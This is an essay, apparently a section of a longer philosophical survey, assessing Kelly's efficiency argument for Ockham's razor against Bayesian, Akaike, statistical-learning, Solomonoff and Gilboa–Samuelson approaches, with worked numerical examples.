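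The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes two principles called Ockham's razor. The first is that it is rational to believe the simpler of two theories, other things being equal, and the second is that it is rational to adopt the simpler theory as a working theory. Kelly's theorem supports something like the second. Fitzpatrick argues that this isn't enough, because people rely on scientific theories in ways that make sense only if they have some confidence in those theories.

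### The passengers' problem

Fitzpatrick starts from Kelly's own view of how much science depends on simplicity. Even the best-tested theory has endless rivals that fit all the evidence so far but make different predictions about the future. One rival to standard aerodynamics matches it up to tonight but predicts that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Kelly holds that only Ockham's razor can narrow such possibilities down to one, and that it therefore "does the heavy lifting in scientific theory choice".

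If Kelly is right, tomorrow's passengers are relying on the razor, so a justification of the razor should also justify boarding the plane. Efficiency doesn't justify boarding. As with the emeralds, an engineer who keeps the standard theory until something refutes it risks fewer changes of mind than one who predicts a disaster on a particular date, but this is true whether or not the aircraft fall tomorrow. Fitzpatrick concludes that Kelly gives us no reason to think the simplest theory will predict tomorrow's events better than a theory picked at random from those that fit the evidence.

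Wesley Salmon had made a similar objection to Karl Popper in 1981. Popper denied that evidence ever makes a theory probable. He recommended preferring highly falsifiable theories that had survived testing, and called their success so far "corroboration". Salmon replied that people rely on scientific theories to build bridges and prescribe medicines. He argued that corroboration measures only past success, so it gives them no reason to trust a well-tested theory's predictions over those of any other unrefuted theory. He thought science could not do without confirmation.

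The efficiency theorem's support for an answer also doesn't depend on how much evidence an inquirer has. The farmer would presumably trust the answer "none" more after 10,000 empty reports than after one. But a simple-first method may give that answer after the first report, and the theorem supports giving it then just as much as later. Kelly accepts this. In his example of counting particles, an inquirer who settles on "two" is "pulled along by the aim of converging to the truth" rather than pushed by accumulating evidence.

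### Belief or policy?

Unlike Popper, Kelly thinks inquirers should believe the theories they choose. As Fitzpatrick reports the argument, someone who only conjectures that the simplest theory is true may never settle on a belief, or may lose time deciding when to start believing it. Converging efficiently therefore requires believing the theory. Kelly builds this idea into a general account of justification he calls logical reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if an efficient convergent method selects it.

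The name recalls the reliabilism of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, for whom a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. That is some reason to rely on a belief the process produces. Kelly's standard doesn't imply that a method is usually right, since Ruth's method can give a false answer in millions of successive reports and still be efficient.

The kind of commitment Kelly has in mind also matters. Jones (2003), in *Is Scientific Theory-Commitment Doxastic or Practical?*, distinguishes believing a theory from only being committed to acting in accordance with it, and argues from empirical evidence that scientists believe their theories. If so, Kelly is right about how scientists treat the theories they adopt. But a reason to form a belief need not be evidence that it is true. A climber who has to jump a crevasse may jump better if he believes he will reach the other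 side, which gives him a reason to believe it even if he has no evidence that he will.

To test whether Kelly's argument supplies confidence, we can offer Ruth a bet on whether zinc's effect will appear in the next 1,000 reports. The theorem doesn't determine what odds she should accept. She could keep answering "none" while betting heavily on zinc, without adding a change of mind. If her bets reveal what she believes, her efficient answers are only a policy about what to assert. We could instead count her answers as her beliefs, but then her beliefs wouldn't help her decide how much to bet on them.

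Fitzpatrick considers whether Kelly could get the odds from a Bayesian, who would have a reason to adopt initial probabilities that lead her to converge efficiently. He replies that this reason still concerns the long run and has nothing to do with accurate predictions tomorrow. He seems to be right, because efficiency is compatible with many different initial probabilities. Suppose two physicists each assert whatever they think more likely than not, and one starts out 60% sure that there is no particle while the other starts out 99% sure. They will give the same answers on the same days, but they should accept very different bets.

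Kelly's supporters can reply that Fitzpatrick asks for too much, since nobody has solved Hume's problem. Kelly and Genin think philosophers have understood epistemic justification too strictly by asking why simpler theories are more likely to be true. In their view, this question leads either to metaphysical claims that nature tends to be simple or to despair. Fitzpatrick agrees that no fully adequate theory of confirmation exists, but he compares Kelly's solution to a reply to skepticism about the external world that gives us no grounds for believing we have hands.

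Lin makes a more modest claim for convergence. He says a method must achieve the best attainable kind of convergence to be justified, but leaves open whether this is enough. Such a standard can rule out some conclusions today, as in the raven problem. It doesn't measure how far to trust the conclusions it allows, but Lin's formulation leaves room for another source of confidence in them.

Kelly could say the same if he gave up the claim that the razor alone justifies our choice of hypothesis. Fitzpatrick mentions Sober's view that in many cases where simplicity seems to matter, local background knowledge is what justifies the choice. Engineers, for example, trust an aircraft because they know a lot about metals and air. But someone could also construct a rival to this background knowledge that agrees with it so far but diverges tomorrow, and we would then need a reason to reject that rival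 too.

### Giving simple hypotheses higher probabilities

In *Simplicity, Truth, and Probability*, Kelly argues that none of the standard statistical defences of simplicity explains, without circularity, how it helps us find true theories. But some of them offer confidence in the simpler hypothesis, which his own argument does not.

The most direct defence is to make simple theories more probable from the start. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed this for equations in 1921, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts. Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. For example, "the curve is a straight line" can't be more probable than "the curve is a straight line or a parabola", because the first implies the second. A Bayesian can answer this by comparing straight lines only with curves that bend. It is harder to answer Kelly's objection that if we can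 justify a preference for simplicity by assigning simple theories a high probability, we can justify any other preference that way too.

A subtler Bayesian argument starts by treating the simpler and the more flexible hypothesis as equally probable. Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols (2018), in *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People*, give the example of a coin that lands heads four times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, this result has a probability of 0.21. A more flexible hypothesis allows the chance of heads to be 10%, 20% and so on up to 80%, all equally likely. A 40% chance of heads fits the result better than a fair coin does, giving it a probability of 0.25. But most of the other values fit badly, and the average is only 0.11. The result therefore makes the fair coin nearly twice as probable as the flexible hypothesis, which is penalised automatically because it spreads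 its probability over a wider range of results.

Kelly replies that treating the two hypotheses equally means treating their settings unequally. In the example, the simple hypothesis gives half the probability to a single setting, while each setting of its rival gets a sixteenth. If we instead give the same probability to each of the eight possible chances of heads, the result makes a 40% chance of heads slightly more probable than a fair coin, at 28% against 23%. Kelly thinks that choosing to treat the hypotheses equally, rather than the settings, begs the question in favour of simplicity.

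Sometimes we know which probabilities to use. In one experiment, Blanchard and colleagues told 178 people about two equally common frog-like species on an imaginary planet. A quarter of "velmos" have two red spots. Some participants read that "zorgits" have one to four spots, and others that they have one to a hundred, with every number equally common. All then heard about a mother with two spots whose young had inherited them. With up to four spots possible, the odds were even, and participants leaned slightly towards zorgits. With up to a hundred, the odds were 25 to 1 for velmos, which participants favoured.

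The experiment is good evidence that people penalise flexible hypotheses. The participants were right to do so because they knew how common each species and each number of spots was, but scientists rarely have such figures for laws of nature.

But a Bayesian can become confident of the simple hypothesis later without favouring it at the start. Suppose two physicists both think it 30% probable that a certain particle doesn't exist. If it does exist, the first expects experiments to detect it fairly soon, and the second expects detection to take longer. The table gives the probability that each assigns to "no particle" as experiments keep failing to detect it.

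| Failed experiments | First physicist | Second physicist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 50% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 60% |

If no particle ever appears, both will eventually become almost certain that there is none. The probabilities of all the possible detection dates add up to 70%, so the share left for later dates must shrink towards zero as time passes. Any initial probability above zero for "no particle" would have the same effect. An inquirer who wants to converge to the truth can't set it at zero, because no evidence could then raise it.

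Kelly's charge of circularity therefore applies more to the speed of learning than to its direction. Unlike the efficiency theorem, this argument gives an inquirer confidence that grows with the evidence. But after 1,000 failures, one physicist thinks the particle probably doesn't exist and the other thinks it probably does, so each must justify their initial probabilities before anyone else should rely on their conclusion.

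### Aiming for accurate predictions

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike took a different approach in 1973, which Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought into the philosophical debate in 1994. Akaike wanted to estimate how well a model will predict new data. A model with more adjustable constants always fits the existing data at least as well, but it partly fits the noise. Akaike's score corrects for this:

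score = log(*L*) − *n*,

where *L* is the probability of the data when the constants have their best-fitting values, and *n* is the number of constants.

Ruth's noisy field trials illustrate how a simpler hypothesis can give better predictions from a small sample even though it is false. Suppose adding zinc raises the yield by 0.05 on average, and the differences between paired plots have a standard deviation of 1. If Ruth assumes that zinc has no effect, her estimate is off by 0.05, a squared error of 0.0025. If she uses the average of 100 measurements instead, her expected squared error is 0.01, which is four times as large. With 10,000 measurements it falls to 0.0001, and the more complex hypothesis does better. This argument requires no initial probabilities, and the benefit it describes comes in the short run.

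Kelly objects that Akaike's score changes the aim from finding the true theory to predicting well. Even if Ruth knew for certain that zinc matters, she should still ignore it when she predicts yields from 100 measurements. Akaike's score also doesn't lead to the true theory in the long run. If zinc has no effect, the score still favours including it about 16% of the time, however large the sample. Another score, the Bayesian information criterion, avoids this by raising the penalty for each constant as the sample grows. In Kelly's example, two unknown averages are really 0.05 and 0.005. The criterion begins to favour "both are zero" at a sample size of around 200, switches to "only one is zero" at around 30,000, and switches to "neither is zero" in the millions.

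Accurate forecasts may also be useless for deciding what to change. If clay soils hold more zinc and also more water, zinc levels may predict the yield even though adding zinc would not change it. Kelly argues that we need the true causal theory for such decisions.

Akaike's result assumes that new data will come from the same source as the old. If the theory that aircraft will start to fall tomorrow is true, this assumption is false, so the result can't give Fitzpatrick's passengers a reason to reject the theory. Akaike's defenders can reply that changing the aim to prediction is an advantage here, because prediction is what the passengers care about, but the result still depends on that assumption.

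Statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind much of machine learning, provides similar guarantees. Suppose a programmer chooses among 100 rules for classifying emails and tests them all on 1,000 random examples. A standard calculation shows that, with at least 95% probability, every rule's error rate on the examples is within about 6 percentage points of its true rate. If she chooses among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, the margin grows to 59 points, which makes the guarantee worthless. Kelly objects that the guarantee depends on having few rules, so 100 very long-winded ones would do just as well as 100 simple ones.

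Tom Sterkenburg nevertheless defends a qualified epistemic justification of simplicity along these lines in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. His later paper on trading fit for simplicity discusses the difficulty that such a justification is relative to a chosen model. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sterkenburg's conclusion but finds it unclear how Occam's razor is relevant to decision making, except where simplicity means that an algorithm needs less computation.

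### Looking for short descriptions

Another tradition measures simplicity by the length of a description. The minimum description length principle recommends the theory that minimises its own length plus the length of the data when compressed using the theory. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff developed a related way of predicting, which gives weight to every computer program that could have produced the data and halves that weight for each extra bit of program length.

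Suppose a 100-bit program produces an endless sequence of zeros and ones. Someone who predicts each digit by a weighted vote of all the programs that fit the sequence so far will make at most 100 mistakes. The weights add up to at most 1, and each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program has a weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰ and is never eliminated, so the total can't be halved more than 100 times. Each additional bit in the shortest true program raises the limit by one mistake.

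Apart from the choice of programming language, Kelly's main objection concerns how data are encoded before they reach the learner. If laboratory instruments record green emeralds as 0 and blue ones as 1, a constant run of green has a short description. If they record grue and bleen instead, the simplest continuation is a switch from green to blue. Kelly can't see how such a convention could indicate anything about emeralds. In *Ockham, Complexity, and Truth*, Kelly adds that researchers in this tradition haven't explained why a bias towards simplicity finds the truth better than other biases.

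The proof about mistakes supports him on this last point, because it works for any weights that add up to no more than 1. A predictor who gave a favourite long program a weight of one half would make at most one mistake if that program were true. The limit on mistakes is low for short programs only because Solomonoff gave them more weight.

Defenders can answer that the choice of language matters less for prediction than for ranking theories. If translating from one language to another takes 500 bits, the limit rises from 100 mistakes to 600, which is still small over a million predictions. But a limit on total mistakes gives little reassurance to someone who has to rely on the next prediction. Also, nobody can carry out Solomonoff's procedure exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will run forever without producing another digit.

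### Why any order may do

Gilboa and Samuelson's *Preferring Simplicity* (2009) comes closest to answering Fitzpatrick's complaint that simple theories might predict no better than randomly chosen ones. In its opening example, Sally and Lisa check whether a bus runs in successive 12-hour periods, recording 1 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. They observe 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Sally chooses the simplest theory, that the bus runs every second period. Lisa treats all theories that fit as equally good, and happens to choose the theory that the sequence follows the binary digits of 43/128. Those digits match the observations so far but continue with a single 1 and then only zeros, so she expects one more bus and then no others.

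In the basic model, an unknown deterministic rule produces the observations, and the agent predicts them one at a time. An agent like Sally orders the possible theories by simplicity and always uses the first one that still fits. Only finitely many theories come before the true one, and she drops a theory only when it predicts wrongly, so her long-run success rate is 100%. An agent like Lisa keeps choosing afresh among theories that disagree about the next observation, and her long-run success rate is only 50%.

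So a preference for simplicity can beat random choice even when success means accurate prediction. But a long-run average doesn't depend on the first million predictions, so passengers can't infer from the result what to expect tomorrow. The theories also needn't be ordered by simplicity. Gilboa and Samuelson emphasise that any order will work if only finitely many theories come before each one, and that a Bayesian's initial probabilities would supply such an order. They conclude that learning requires some prejudice, from whatever source, in addition to evidence. Their argument isn't circular, but it doesn't explain why the prejudice should favour simple theories. Kelly's theorem does more to explain this, since it distinguishes a method that tries simple theories first from methods that start elsewhere.

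They also ask whether it would be enough for an agent to keep a theory until it fails and then choose another at random. This works if every theory has a fixed positive weight in the random choice, because she will eventually choose the true one and keep it. The method can fail if she never happens to choose the true theory. In their example, no resource ever arrives, but the agent keeps choosing theories on which it will arrive once, on some date in the near future. She is wrong half the time, even though she keeps each theory until it fails.

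If a computer program can carry out the agent's policy, another program can work out each of her predictions and produce the opposite. So no computable policy can guarantee a success rate above 50% against every computable source of data.

Natural scientists may prefer to defend the razor by its past successes. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) mentions this defence alongside Kelly's, and cautions that we need to check which version of the razor was responsible for each success. Past successes may well support a particular use of simplicity in a field with many similar cases. They can't answer Hume's problem of induction, because relying on them assumes that what worked in the past will keep working.

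### Hypotheses that no evidence could separate

Suppose one physicist adds to current physics a particle that never interacts with anything, and another denies that it exists. Their theories make the same predictions about every possible observation. Most people would think Ockham's razor clearly favours the theory without the particle, because the particle explains nothing.

Kelly's argument can't favour either theory. As with the hidden white ravens, the evidence is the same whichever theory is true, so there are no convergent methods whose changes of mind we could compare. Genin and Kelly's definition of simplicity doesn't rank the two theories, because whichever is true, the other is false but never refuted. Lin's definition doesn't either, because exactly the same evidence is compatible with both.

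According to Fitzpatrick, Kelly is happy to accept this limit. In such cases the razor can at most lead us to a theory that gets all the observations right. Scientific realists, who think science can discover the truth about unobservable things, have sometimes used simplicity to choose between theories with the same observable consequences. They may reply that Kelly sets too high a standard by requiring a method to converge in every possible world.

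The same limit affects many uses of the razor in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites materialists who reject a separate realm of mind and philosophers who deny that abstract mathematical objects exist. If these disputes make no difference to any possible observation, efficiency can't support the side with fewer entities. One side can still have a higher Bayesian probability, but only if it had one from the start, because evidence that both theories predict equally well doesn't change their relative probability.

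### Questions without a convergent method

Convergence can also be impossible when evidence is relevant to the question. Effect accounting has no convergent method if infinitely many effects could be real, even if Ruth asks only whether the number of elements that matter is finite or infinite. A new effect could appear each time she answers "finite", so she might return to that wrong answer forever.

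*Realism, rhetoric, and reliability* gives a general test for questions with countably many possible answers and pieces of evidence. Such a question has a convergent method exactly when we can divide each answer into countably many parts, each of which, if true, will eventually become refutable. We can divide "finitely many elements matter" this way, but not "infinitely many elements matter". One part of the first answer is "exactly zinc and boron matter", which any further effect would refute once both of those effects have appeared.

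Fitzpatrick doubts that scientists often know enough to guarantee convergence. Ruth's guarantee depends on there being no false positives and on every real effect appearing eventually. If she can't defend these assumptions, she can still use a simple-first method, but Kelly's theorem no longer gives her a reason to.

### Which uses of simplicity does the argument cover?

Efficiency is most relevant when extra complexity would eventually appear in the data but may take arbitrarily long to appear. Kelly and Schulte have applied the argument to such problems, including fitting curves, inferring causes from correlations and finding conservation laws. Kelly also applies it to ordinary hypothesis testing. If a scientist asks whether a precise law is true, and evidence would refute it if it were false, then the law is the simplest answer until it is refuted. This fits the common practice of treating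 such a law as the null hypothesis, which a researcher keeps unless the data count against it.

In these cases the argument supports a bolder use of the razor than some philosophers have defended. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a razor of silence from a razor of denial. If zinc is enough to explain the trials, Ruth follows the razor of silence by not asserting that boron matters as well, and the razor of denial by asserting that it doesn't. Silence is safer, because "zinc matters" is always at least as probable as "zinc matters and boron doesn't". But to converge on exactly which elements matter, she must eventually deny that boron has an effect if none appears.

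Other scientific appeals to simplicity fit the argument less well. Psychologists disagree about whether chimpanzees understand what others can see or merely respond to their behaviour. Some favour the behavioural view because it attributes fewer mental abilities to chimpanzees. Others think chimpanzees do understand what others see, because this explains many experiments in the same way, whereas the behavioural view needs a different explanation for each. If researchers can always add another behavioural explanation after a new experiment, the evidence may never separate the two views, and efficiency gives no reason to prefer either.

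Biologists similarly infer that the common ancestor of birds had wings, because otherwise wings would have had to evolve many times. Kelly's argument could apply if each additional origin of wings were bound to leave traces that someone would eventually find. But fossils decay and lineages die out, so biologists need evidence about how evolution works to support their preference for fewer changes.
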